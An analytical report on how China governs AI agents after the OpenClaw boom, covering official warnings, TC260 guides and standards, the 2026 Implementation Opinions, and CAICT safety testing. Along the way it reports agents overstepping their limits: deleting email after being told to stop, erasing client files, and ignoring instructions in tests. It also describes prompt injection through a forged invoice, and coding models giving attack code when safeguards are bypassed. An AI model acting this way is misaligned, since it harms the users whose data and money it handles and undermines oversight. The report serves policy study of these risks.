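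Two days later, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security drew attention to the growing number of installations open to the internet (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). About a week after CNCERT's alert, the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-espionage, published its own guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The title refers to "raising lobsters", the Chinese nickname for using OpenClaw. The ministry warned of risks to society as well as to individual computers, because criminals could hijack agents to spread disinformation or commit fraud.

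*Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that on 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China issued separate recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. The two bodies advised companies to keep people in charge of high-risk actions.

These warnings reached a large audience. The title of the State Security manual drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's alert over 100,000 times. These figures don't measure how many readers changed their settings.

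### From a warning about one product to a guide for all agents

TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity and AI safety standards, published a draft practice guide on "OpenClaw-type" agents on 31 March. It accepted comments until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026). The draft covered how to install, configure, use and remove an agent. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reports that it also covered cloud security and the outside components an agent depends on.

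The final guide, which TC260 released on 1 July, applies to AI agents in general. Three Chinese authorities issued a national policy on agents between the draft and the final version. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) summarises the guide's main points: companies should assess an agent's security before using it, strengthen its settings before deployment, strictly control its permissions and securely erase its data when they retire it.

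The document is a practice guide, not a mandatory national standard, although MLex describes these points as requirements. USITO, which represents American technology companies in China, says in *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* that the guide is meant to help people and organisations use agents securely under existing law. The guide is not a required audit, but a company that ignores it could still break China's cybersecurity or personal-data laws if its agent leaks customers' records.

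The AIIA's April guide is more detailed. It recommends that providers switch off high-risk tools by default and that users have a person confirm any action that transfers money, deletes important files or sends out sensitive data. It also recommends that companies keep important logs for at least six months and appoint an administrator who can shut the agent down. If Summer Yue's agent had needed a separate confirmation to delete messages, her instruction to ask first would have mattered much less.

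Several of the companies that helped write the AIIA guide also sell OpenClaw hosting or adapted versions of it. They know the products well, but they would benefit from rules that customers can meet while still using the service. The guide ends with a checklist that users and providers fill in themselves, so an outsider would have to trust that their answers are accurate.

### A count of vulnerabilities is not a count of harms

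The China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security, which is separate from MIIT's database, recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April, according to Xinhua. They ranged from faulty access controls to critical errors in the code.

The figure of 111 OpenClaw flaws is high for two weeks, but some may be older flaws that the database added in a batch, and attackers may not have used any of them. Popular software also attracts more researchers, who find more flaws, and the developer may fix many of them before anyone is harmed. Severity matters too, since one serious flaw that thousands of owners leave unpatched can do more damage than a hundred minor ones.

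Earlier counts of disclosed flaws differ. *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示* reports at least 110 by 28 February, while the later warning to industrial companies mentions just over 80. The total can't have fallen in the meantime, so the sources must be counting different things. Only three of the 110 had publicly available code that demonstrated an attack.

Vulnerability counts also leave out harm that occurs without a code flaw or an attacker. A consultant in Shanghai surnamed Luo told The Wire China that when he asked QClaw to sort his files into two folders, it permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports he had written for clients. Other users reported that their agents had given strangers personal information or company accounts.

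Some users received large bills because an agent running in the background keeps incurring charges for model use, and the AIIA warns that one can get stuck repeating the same calls. OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classifies such bills as an incident because users had actually lost money. The classification is AI-generated, but the monitor links it to a China News report of 20 March. These cases are better evidence of harm than the 111 vulnerabilities, though they come from press reports and users' own accounts, and there seems to be no total for China. Any count would also miss people who never noticed a leak.

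### Local promotion and central caution

Cities were offering grants for OpenClaw businesses in the same weeks that national agencies were warning about the software. Kendra Schaefer, who researches Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks local governments moved too soon. In *Raising lobsters* (Wain-Williams, 2026), she argues that some local officials can't tell a workable AI project from a fashionable one, and that the national authorities then had to slow them down.

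This explanation is incomplete because the central government was also promoting agents. It had set its "AI plus" targets the year before, and Schaefer herself says Beijing encouraged local governments to support AI in ways that suited local conditions. A district official in Shenzhen who funded OpenClaw projects could reasonably claim to be carrying out national policy.

The warnings also left room for continued growth, because apart from the limits on state employers, they only gave advice on running OpenClaw more safely. On 1 April, the day after TC260 published its draft, ByteDance opened OpenClaw's official download site in China. The AIIA's April guide described pilot projects in finance, manufacturing and government that used private installations cut off from outside networks. The March restrictions covered banks and government agencies, among other employers, so they were probably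 aimed at staff who installed the agent on office computers on their own, not at every official trial.

Yin Tongyue, chairman of the carmaker Chery, told Bloomberg that he had asked his staff to wait to use OpenClaw until the company could train them. Tuya Smart, a cloud company, gave its whole workforce "digital employees" based on modified versions of OpenClaw and built six layers of defence around them. Its security chief acknowledged that the agents had put more pressure on his team. Liang Hongwei of Alibaba Cloud told Xinhua that unregulated use by employees was risky and recommended running the agent in the cloud, a service his employer sells.

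In March, Schaefer told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond very quickly to new technology, but that adoption of OpenClaw and similar tools was "still outpacing them". TC260 had not yet published its draft, and Bloomberg noted that no regulation specifically covered who was responsible for an agent's actions. Her remark fits the evidence from those weeks, when companies could install OpenClaw in minutes and authorities were still issuing advice. By July companies had a detailed national guide, but nobody had shown how many followed it.

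### Use after the warnings, and version 2.0

It is unclear whether people in China used OpenClaw less after the warnings. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm TechBuzz China, told Wain-Williams that some organisations had reportedly restricted it and that some users had paid people to uninstall it. Luo, the consultant who lost his documents, said he would never let AI touch his work computer again. But the AIIA described larger pilots, and the companies continued to invest in adapted versions. Casual users may have given up OpenClaw while businesses expanded their use of it. The cloud companies could settle the question by publishing how many of their hosted agents remain active each month.

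On 30 August 2026, the OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the project now that Steinberger works at OpenAI, released version 2.0. It made installation faster, redesigned the interface and let several people share a cloud session. The security defaults changed much less. The technology site The Register found that the sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code, was still off by default, and that the software stored passwords and access keys unencrypted. The new shared sessions also lacked firm file and network barriers between users.

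CNCERT's complaint about weak default settings therefore still partly applied almost six months later, and easier installation may have brought in more users who don't know which settings to change. Users of Chinese hosted versions depend on the settings their provider has chosen. The AIIA guide recommends that providers build isolation into the set-up where needed, so a provider that follows it could give its customers stricter defaults than OpenClaw's own.

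## China's policy on AI agents and the standards that follow from it

On 8 May 2026, while TC260 was still revising its guide to OpenClaw-type agents, three Chinese authorities issued a national policy covering all types of agents. They were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet and AI regulator; the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; and MIIT. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation, titled *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*.

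The Implementation Opinions apply the "AI plus" initiative, with its 70% target for 2027, to agents. Of their 38 numbered points, four concern technology and standards, ten concern safety, nineteen describe uses to promote, and five concern industry growth.

### Which systems and which decisions

The Implementation Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The invoice agent clearly fits this definition. The definition sets no minimum for any of these abilities, so it is unclear whether it covers an assistant that drafts replies and waits for someone to click "send". It also covers robots, since the promoted uses include machines that clean hotels and handle hazardous materials.

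A loose definition of "agent" does little harm in a policy statement. It would matter more if companies had to register their agents, because they would need to know which of their products the definition covers.

Point 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users should keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them, and the agent should not go beyond what users have authorised.

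A company could apply this to its invoice agent by letting the agent file messages on its own, requiring approval for payments, and leaving changes to a supplier's bank details to the bookkeeper. The Implementation Opinions do not assign any of these actions to a category. Geopolitechs lists similar open questions, such as whether an agent may place orders, delete files or approve loans automatically.

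For irreversible actions, the user's final say is effective only if the agent has to stop and ask first. A bookkeeper who learns of a payment the next morning has exercised the right to know, but may be unable to recover the money. It is also unclear who the "user" is when a company runs the agent and a supplier or customer bears the consequences.

China's national standard for AI customer service took effect on 1 September 2026. According to KBC's *China implements new national standard for AI customer service*, the AI may explain refund rules, collect documents and open a request. Final confirmation of refunds, prices, discounts, compensation and contract changes must come from a human employee or "a standardized procedure". Allowing a procedure in place of a person weakens the safeguard, since a company could presumably automate it.

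### Promotion and restraint in the same sectors

The nineteen promoted uses cover scientific research, industry, consumer services, public welfare and government. They include agents that schedule factory production, manage electricity supply, detect credit-card fraud, grade homework, interpret medical images, review evidence for courts and help officials process applications. The authorities also plan pilot programmes, events that bring developers and customers together, and app stores for agents.

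Point 11 treats agents differently according to their use and potential impact. For "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the relevant sector regulators are to decide which uses are permissible. They are also to apply testing, product recalls and filing requirements, under which a provider registers its product with an authority. For lower-risk areas such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on companies' own compliance assessments, information reporting, rules set by platforms and industry self-regulation.

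The Implementation Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but some of the promoted uses are likely to fall within them. For example, point 26 promotes hospital agents that suggest diagnoses from scans, and point 3 supports mandatory standards in healthcare. Point 11 would allow regulators to restrict the use of such an agent, require tests or order a recall. Developers are therefore officially encouraged to build these agents, but may later face conditions on selling them. Point 3 also names transport, media and public security as areas for mandatory standards. It does not name finance, although point 21 promotes agents that monitor transactions and assess credit risk.

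The invoice agent would probably fall into the lower-risk group because it does office work, even though it can transfer money. So would many personal uses of OpenClaw. QClaw was doing ordinary office work, sorting files, when it erased a consultant's client reports in Shanghai. A regulator that looked only at the sector would miss much of this risk. If it also considered an agent's permissions, it could treat a payment agent more strictly than one that summarises meetings. The reference to "potential impacts" in point 11 allows for this stricter approach.

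Geopolitechs describes China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". That fits the timing, since companies were already selling agents widely before the authorities issued the policy. But the policy is also cautious. Deployment should proceed "from the easy to the difficult and step by step", in the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China.

According to Outlook India, Chinese companies postponed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finalised its rules on generative AI, then released several major products after the rules took effect that August. But no comparable binding rules for agents were in place when the OpenClaw craze began.

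Officials had reasons besides safety to take an interest in AI agents. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a policy summary, notes that the Implementation Opinions appeared just over two weeks after Chinese authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a developer of general-purpose agents. It interprets the decision as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive. The Opinions also promote domestic open-source software and agents that work with open-source chips and operating systems.

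### What legal force the Implementation Opinions have

The Implementation Opinions do not by themselves create duties that an authority could enforce against a company. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) calls them a "concrete measure" for carrying out the "AI plus" initiative. In it, the agency's official said that the three authorities would improve supporting policies and coordinate their work. Rules with legal force would have to come from those policies or from existing law.

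The policy's text supports this reading. It contains no commencement date or penalties, and many of its points begin with verbs such as "explore", "encourage" and "support". Even under the provision on filing, testing and recalls, regulators should act "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a regulator would need a legal power from elsewhere to recall an unsafe agent. Xinhua's English report calls the document "guidelines".

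Point 2 of the policy calls for the development of tools for detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, but it sets no level that a product must reach and does not specify who must build the tools. Some reports make it sound stricter. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which carries Reuters' reporting, describes "rules" that require developers to become better at all three tasks.

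China's rules on human-like AI services, which are separate from the Implementation Opinions, took effect on 15 July 2026. An AI-generated note gives that date as the one on which the Opinions became enforceable, apparently because the two documents were confused. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the CAC and four other agencies issued the rules on 10 April. The rules have numbered articles and specific prohibitions, including a ban on offering virtual partners to minors. They apply to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt productivity assistants, so they would not cover the invoice agent. The Implementation Opinions also warn about agents that make children and elderly people emotionally dependent, which may explain the confusion.

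Binding rules on ethics review also apply to some agent projects. On 2 April, MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. An institution can pay an outside service centre to conduct a review, but the same centre cannot conduct both reviews of one project. This gives some developers an outside check before work starts, but it does not audit the finished agent or track changes to the agent's permissions after a customer installs it.

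The Implementation Opinions matter to companies even though they carry no penalties. A developer of medical agents now knows that regulators may later require filing and tests, and it would be cheaper to keep the necessary records from the start. Officials can also use the policy to justify new standards and pilot projects. These effects depend on what the authorities do next.

The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* reports that China's 2026–2030 digital development plan calls for broader AI legislation and specific rules for agents. The digital development plan also puts adoption of smart devices and agents at 40% in 2025, but still gives no method for calculating that combined figure.

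Chinese experts disagree about how soon China should pass a general AI law. In April, legal scholars at Nanjing University proposed a short "basic law" that would treat automated decision-making with systemic effects as high-risk. AI Safety in China notes that two articles in state media the same month argued against a comprehensive law, saying it would be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly.

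### The kinds of Chinese standard

China marks its mandatory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. A recommended standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires companies to follow it. A third mark, GB/Z, identifies national technical guidance. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a page from an American consultancy, lists four main standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025. The one on labelling AI-generated content is mandatory, and the other three are recommended.

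TC260 also issues practice guides, which it can prepare more quickly and which do not bind companies by themselves. A guide can still become important if a regulator bases tests on it or TC260 turns it into a national standard. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a draft guide from March 2026 that is the basis for testing internet-connected cameras under a planned labelling scheme. In April, TC260 received a proposal for a national standard that would build on the guide.

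The table lists the main documents on agents, with the type and current stage of each. Only the mandatory standard would bind companies directly, and it is still being drafted.

| Subject | Kind of document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to agents and standards needed | TC260 research report | Published in spring 2026 |
| Data processing by agents | Proposed standard | Proposal discussed in April 2026 |
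| Interconnection and agent identities | National guidance in seven parts, GB/Z 185 | Released on 26 June 2026 |
| Secure use of agents | TC260 practice guide | Final version released on 1 July 2026 |
| Interaction between agents and with tools | TC260 practice guide | Draft, with comments due by 12 August 2026 |
| Agent safety | Mandatory national standard | Drafting under way by mid-September 2026 |

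### From a list of threats to proposed standards

TC260's 90-page report on agents identifies eleven security threats and measures to reduce them. According to AI Safety in China, the report organises them by what an agent is doing, whether it is perceiving, planning, remembering or acting. This is useful because one attack can affect several stages. A forged invoice with hidden instructions first reaches the agent through perception. If the agent stores the fraudster's bank details, the attack also affects its memory, and a later payment can go to the fraudster even after someone has deleted the original message.

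The report focuses on problems that companies already face, such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and errors that spread from one part of a system to another. It also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help with more serious losses of control.

It recommends eight new standards and gives priority to six of them over the next one to two years. The first would set out a general security framework. Others would cover testing and evaluation, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the classification of uses by security level. The testing standard could give laboratories a common method for measuring how often an agent follows a hidden instruction. The classification standard could make the division in point 11 of the Implementation Opinions workable by giving companies a procedure for deciding whether an agent belongs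 in the stricter group. If TC260 keeps to its schedule, some of these standards may not appear until 2028.

SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) describes a standards proposal from April that would apply the same security requirements to information an agent derives from data as to the original data. If an agent summarises a confidential salary file, the summary and any copy in the agent's memory would need the same protection as the file. Without this rule, limits on who can open the file would not stop the agent from later repeating its contents to someone else.

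The proposal would also require two people to verify an agent's actions in some high-impact cases, such as those involving critical infrastructure, government bodies or automated high-risk operations. A second person can catch an error the first missed, but the check weakens if both approve hundreds of routine requests each day.

### Identities for agents and security between them

China's market regulator released the seven-part guidance on interconnection on 26 June. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the guidance covers the overall architecture, identity codes and the use of tools. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) says it is meant to give agents a common way to identify themselves, find one another, work together and use outside tools.

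For example, a company's purchasing agent might need to order parts from a supplier's sales agent. Without a shared system, the two companies would have to build their own connection, and the sales agent might have no reliable way to know whose agent had placed the order. With a common identity code, the sales agent could look up who runs the purchasing agent. According to Cao, the state broadcaster CCTV emphasised the commercial benefit, which is that companies could build products from standard components at lower cost and release them sooner.

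The identity system could also help with safety, because investigators could more easily find the operator of an agent that sends fraudulent orders. The Implementation Opinions propose a registration platform that would hold information on each agent's developer, abilities and compliance certificates. But an identity code only shows which agent is acting, not whether it is reliable or whether its owner approved a particular purchase. Biometric Update notes that China's digital development plan does not yet specify how to authenticate agents' identities or establish their authority to act for a user.

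TC260's July draft deals more directly with the security of these connections. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that it proposes safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with external tools. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* identifies it as a practice guide, so the word "requirements" in its title doesn't make it binding. TC260 accepted comments on the draft for two weeks from 29 July. Such a guide would be relevant to the Singapore trial in which an agent followed harmful instructions that a chatbot gave it in conversation.

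### The planned mandatory standard

By the end of July, Chinese authorities had approved a project to develop a mandatory national standard for agents, according to MLex. Drafting had begun by mid-September. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety.

MLex expects the standard to extend binding requirements, which now cover AI-generated content and training data, to the actions of autonomous systems. A company selling an invoice agent can currently treat TC260's advice on permissions and security checks as good practice. But if a mandatory standard required confirmation before every payment, a product without that step would break the rules even if it had never paid a forged invoice.

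How much the standard improves safety will depend on details such as which agents it covers, whether it requires tests by an independent laboratory, and whether agents must be retested after a major update. Developers could easily meet a standard that required only a written risk assessment without making their agents much safer. A strict technical requirement, however, could quickly become outdated or exclude small developers that cannot afford the tests. The drafters can draw on the existing practice guides, but the mandatory version may not adopt all of their advice.

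The project is also separate from the mandatory standards that the Implementation Opinions support for healthcare, transport, media and public security. A hospital agent could eventually have to meet both a general safety standard and a medical one.

### Framework 3.0 and loss of control

On 14 September 2026, China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes AI risks and recommends ways to reduce them. The framework is not mandatory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, similarly thought version 2.0 could preview later technical standards and possibly regulations.

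Version 3.0 pays more attention to agents and to embodied AI, meaning systems that act through robots or other machines. Wen says this reflects the move from models that answer questions to agents whose actions affect the real world. The framework also calls for better security in open-source software and supply chains, which is relevant to agents such as OpenClaw that anyone can extend with add-ons. Zerkalo.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ* lists excessive permissions, malicious instructions, hijacked agents and leaked credentials among the risks. All four appeared in official warnings about OpenClaw or in users' experience of it.

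Earlier versions had already described a more extreme danger. Version 1.0, from September 2024, did not rule out that a future AI could obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, according to Outlook India. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival.

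The accounts of version 3.0 in China Daily and Zerkalo.az focus on agents' permissions, security and physical effects. They do not mention this scenario, so they do not show whether version 3.0 strengthens, repeats or drops it.

The Implementation Opinions use a narrower idea, "loss of operational control", and list it alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks and software vulnerabilities. An agent that keeps deleting email after its owner tells it to stop is out of control in this sense, even if it isn't seeking power. The distinction matters because a stop button and limited permissions might be enough to control the email agent but not a system that can copy itself to other computers.

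According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts find the extreme scenarios unrealistic because they depend on an agent having unlimited resources and permissions. People can restrict an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down. This argument is reasonable where someone sets those limits and they work, but many OpenClaw owners did not set them, and a more capable system might find a way around them. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged vigilance over advanced models that escape isolated test environments and attack real systems outside, so at least part of the Chinese government takes this second risk seriously.

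### Whether failures have to reach an authority

China's AI emergency-response guide, which TC260 released in September 2025, covers some agent failures, but it is unclear whether it covers others. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident in the guide: harmful or illegal content, data security problems such as leaks and tampering, and cyberattacks. The guide does not mention loss of control.

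An agent that sends customers' records to a stranger would fall under data security, and one that an attacker hijacks through prompt injection could count as a cyberattack. If the invoice agent misreads a number and pays ten times the correct amount, none of the three types clearly fits, because nobody has attacked the agent, no data has leaked, and it has not produced illegal content. The deleted documents in Shanghai are a borderline case, since the agent damaged data while trying to follow its owner's instructions.

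The guide sorts incidents into four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is in the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is in the second. A single wrong payment would probably be in the lowest level, if it counted at all. Many small failures of the same agent could therefore go unreported, even though together they would reveal a serious fault.

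The guide is mainly for AI service providers. It advises them to prepare response teams, monitor their systems, contain an incident by suspending the service or retraining the model, and review it afterwards. They should also notify regulators of significant incidents. AI Safety in China describes this as a requirement, but the guide is a TC260 practice guide, so a legal duty would have to come from another rule. The newsletter gives no deadline for notifying regulators. It mentions sharing knowledge after an incident but not publishing the reports.

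The guide is not written mainly for companies that only use agents, though they may be the first to notice a failure. Such a company can tell its provider, which can pass the information on, but if it quietly corrects a mistaken payment and changes a setting, the provider and the regulator may never learn of the error.

China also has measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents. They would cover an agent failure only if it counted as a cybersecurity incident. That is easier to argue for a stolen access key than for a wrong payment by an agent that nobody attacked. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 did not settle which agent failures count. It added an article that supports AI development and better risk monitoring, but AI Safety in China found no new binding obligations for AI developers in it.

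The Implementation Opinions propose other ways to reveal failures. They call for information reporting on lower-risk agents, early warnings about flaws in software that agents depend on, and a voluntary credit system for agent companies, under which industry organisations could penalise a company for concealing defects. The credit system might encourage providers that value their reputation to disclose problems, but a provider with defects to hide could choose not to join.

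## How agents are tested in China and what companies have promised

China may not have a national standard for testing AI agents until 2028, even if TC260 keeps to its schedule. In the meantime, CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, tests agents with its AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched in April 2024.

### What the AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 covers

CAICT released version 2.0 in February 2026. The original version covered content safety, application safety and adversarial safety, which is how well a system withstands attempts to manipulate it. According to AI Safety in China, the new version also covers agents, agent platforms and safety in sectors such as energy, finance and transport. It adds "frontier safety", which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains.

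The frontier tests have some precedent. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, notes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the 2024 benchmark had topics called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity".

To detect deception, testers have to compare what an agent reports with what it did, because asking it questions won't reveal the deception. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier and reports that everything went well, testers have to check that report against the accounts.

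### How a product comes to be tested

Companies choose whether to take part. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for the first batch of 2026 tests. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results.

The AIIA, the industry alliance behind the April guide to OpenClaw, helps CAICT find participants. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that the alliance has 1,439 member organisations. CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, so it tests members of a body it helps to manage. This gives CAICT access to many developers, but also a reason not to embarrass companies it wants to take part in the next round of tests.

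Voluntary registration can make agents look safer than they are, because companies that expect to fail may not register. For example, if half of the 20 phone agents on the market are safe, and the companies selling eight safe agents and two unsafe ones register, 80% of the tested agents will pass, although only 50% of all 20 would. CAICT can avoid this problem with open models, because it can download and run them without the developer's help.

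The categories for the 2026 tests, which include coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models, don't exactly match the areas of version 2.0. ChinAI translates another item as "intelligent agent safety/security automation tests". CAICT lists it under security capabilities that use AI, so it may measure how well agents do security work rather than how safe they are.

### Phone and computer agents that don't refuse

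CAICT's first results for 2026 cover agents that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. AI Safety in China reports that these agents rarely generated harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

The same product can do well on content tests and badly on task tests. A phone agent might refuse to write a threatening message but agree to send the owner's contact list to a stranger, because nothing in that request sounds offensive. Developers may also have prepared more for content tests. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT's November 2025 report on AI safety observed that Chinese evaluations focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

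The newsletter's account of the on-device results doesn't give the number of agents, their names, the tasks or the refusal rates, so "many" could mean six agents out of ten or thirty out of a hundred. To interpret refusal rates, readers would also need to know the share of ordinary tasks that the agents wrongly refused, because a useless agent that refused everything would pass every safety test.

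In July 2025, CAICT released a technical report, *Terminal AI Agent Safety*, which City News Service (2025) describes as China's first report on safety protocols for agents in end-user and enterprise systems. The report sets out ways to control a model's behaviour, protect data and define how people and agents should interact.

### The fuller results for coding models

CAICT has published much more detail about coding models, which write software and form the basis of coding agents. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

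The tests covered faulty code and deliberate misuse. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to get around the models' safeguards, the models rejected fewer than 40% of requests. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

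These figures show that CAICT can report the number of systems, the type of task and the failure rate. They also give a software company good reason to check a coding agent's work before releasing the code. But the company can't tell from the ratings alone which model to avoid, since it's possible that both high-risk models are DeepSeek's or that neither is.

### What anonymous results can tell a buyer

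ChinAI notes that most of the results in CAICT's November 2025 report are anonymous. The on-device results show that many phone agents carry out malicious requests, so a company that wants to give its staff such agents could block access to payments or run its own tests before buying. Because these results are anonymous, the company can't tell which agent performed best or whether the one it already uses was tested.

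A regulator can use anonymous results to decide which problem a new standard should address first, but it would need a company's name to order that company to fix its product. MIIT could presumably ask CAICT for the names. Officials elsewhere, such as those at a provincial health authority choosing a hospital agent, might see only the anonymous results, like any other buyer.

Anonymity makes companies more likely to volunteer for a test, because the results can't embarrass them. It also avoids a public ranking of the agents that are easiest to misuse, which would help criminals choose their targets. A developer can fix a problem in private, but it faces less pressure to do so if its customers never find out.

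Some anonymous results reveal very little. CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to induce it. That means the rate tripled, but it could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Similarly, if CAICT published only the names of companies that earned the planned certificates, a buyer couldn't tell whether a missing company had failed or had never registered.

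Other testers do name products, and CAICT has occasionally done so too. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, published an assessment naming Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it had completed about three weeks after the model's release. The Israeli company Irregular reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *研究：智谱AI成功模拟复杂网络攻击 测试中多次无视指令*.

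Chinese researchers have also published a score for OpenClaw. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with 55 measures in four areas, from the underlying model to data protection. The researchers work for the telecommunications company China Mobile and submitted their draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an international body that develops internet standards. OpenClaw scores 9.09 out of 100 in the accompanying slides (IETF, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*).

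The researchers calculate the score by averaging the agent's pass rates on the measures in each of four areas, then combining the four averages using weights. The weights on the slides add up to 102%, so at least one must be wrong, though this could change the result by no more than two points. The score is preliminary, applies to a version of OpenClaw from February 2026 and comes from a proposal that the IETF has not adopted. It is still more useful to OpenClaw users than a result for an unnamed agent.

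### The benchmark is broader than its published results

The 2024 benchmark was fairly broad, but the results CAICT published in 2025 were narrower. Its May 2025 update covered only hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Ding first concluded that the benchmark's scope had shrunk, but corrected himself after finding the coding tests. AI Safety in China takes those tests into account and still describes the published results as narrower than the original plan.

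Version 2.0 is broader still, but the test categories for the first half of 2026 cover only some of its areas. When the newsletter reviewed them in the spring, it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier and sector risks and publish the results. The coding tests covered one kind of dangerous misuse, writing attack code, but didn't measure whether an agent deceives its user or resists being stopped.

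CAICT's priorities may partly explain the order. Its November 2025 report ranked loss of control and self-awareness in very advanced AI as a "medium-low" priority because it considered them unlikely in the near term, though very severe. Practical difficulty is probably another reason. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) acknowledged that AI safety is becoming harder to test and that defences are still at an exploratory stage.

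CAICT has a test method for agents and has published some results, which partly meets the second and third of the five checks. The published results for on-device agents do not show how an invoice agent in a company's accounting system would behave.

### Tests of the cloud platforms that host OpenClaw

After OpenClaw became popular, the AIIA began testing the security of cloud platforms and collecting good practices from their operators. AI Safety in China explains that the alliance saw cloud providers as the best place to influence agent safety. A single provider's settings can protect thousands of customers.

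A test of the platform can't show whether a customer has given an agent too much access. A secure server would not have saved Summer Yue's email, because the agent had permission to delete it. The newsletter doesn't report scores, failure rates or platform names from the tests. Tencent, Baidu and other alliance members sell OpenClaw hosting, so buyers would have more reason to trust a good result if the AIIA published its method and named the platforms that did badly.

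Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University also disclosed a vulnerability in OpenClaw and supplied a patch. Testing benefits users most directly when it leads to a repair like this, even without a published score.

### Concordia AI and other testers

Concordia AI, which publishes *AI Safety in China*, also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to test models from Chinese and foreign developers. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reported in *2026世界人工智能大會* (2026) that the platform was monitoring 47 frontier models.

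*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an article on the platform's earlier version, describes a "Risk Index" for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The cyberattack and loss-of-control indices are the most relevant to agents because they concern what a model might do with tools. Over about a year, the highest recorded index rose by 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the riskiest model, so a single new release can raise them even if most models become safer.

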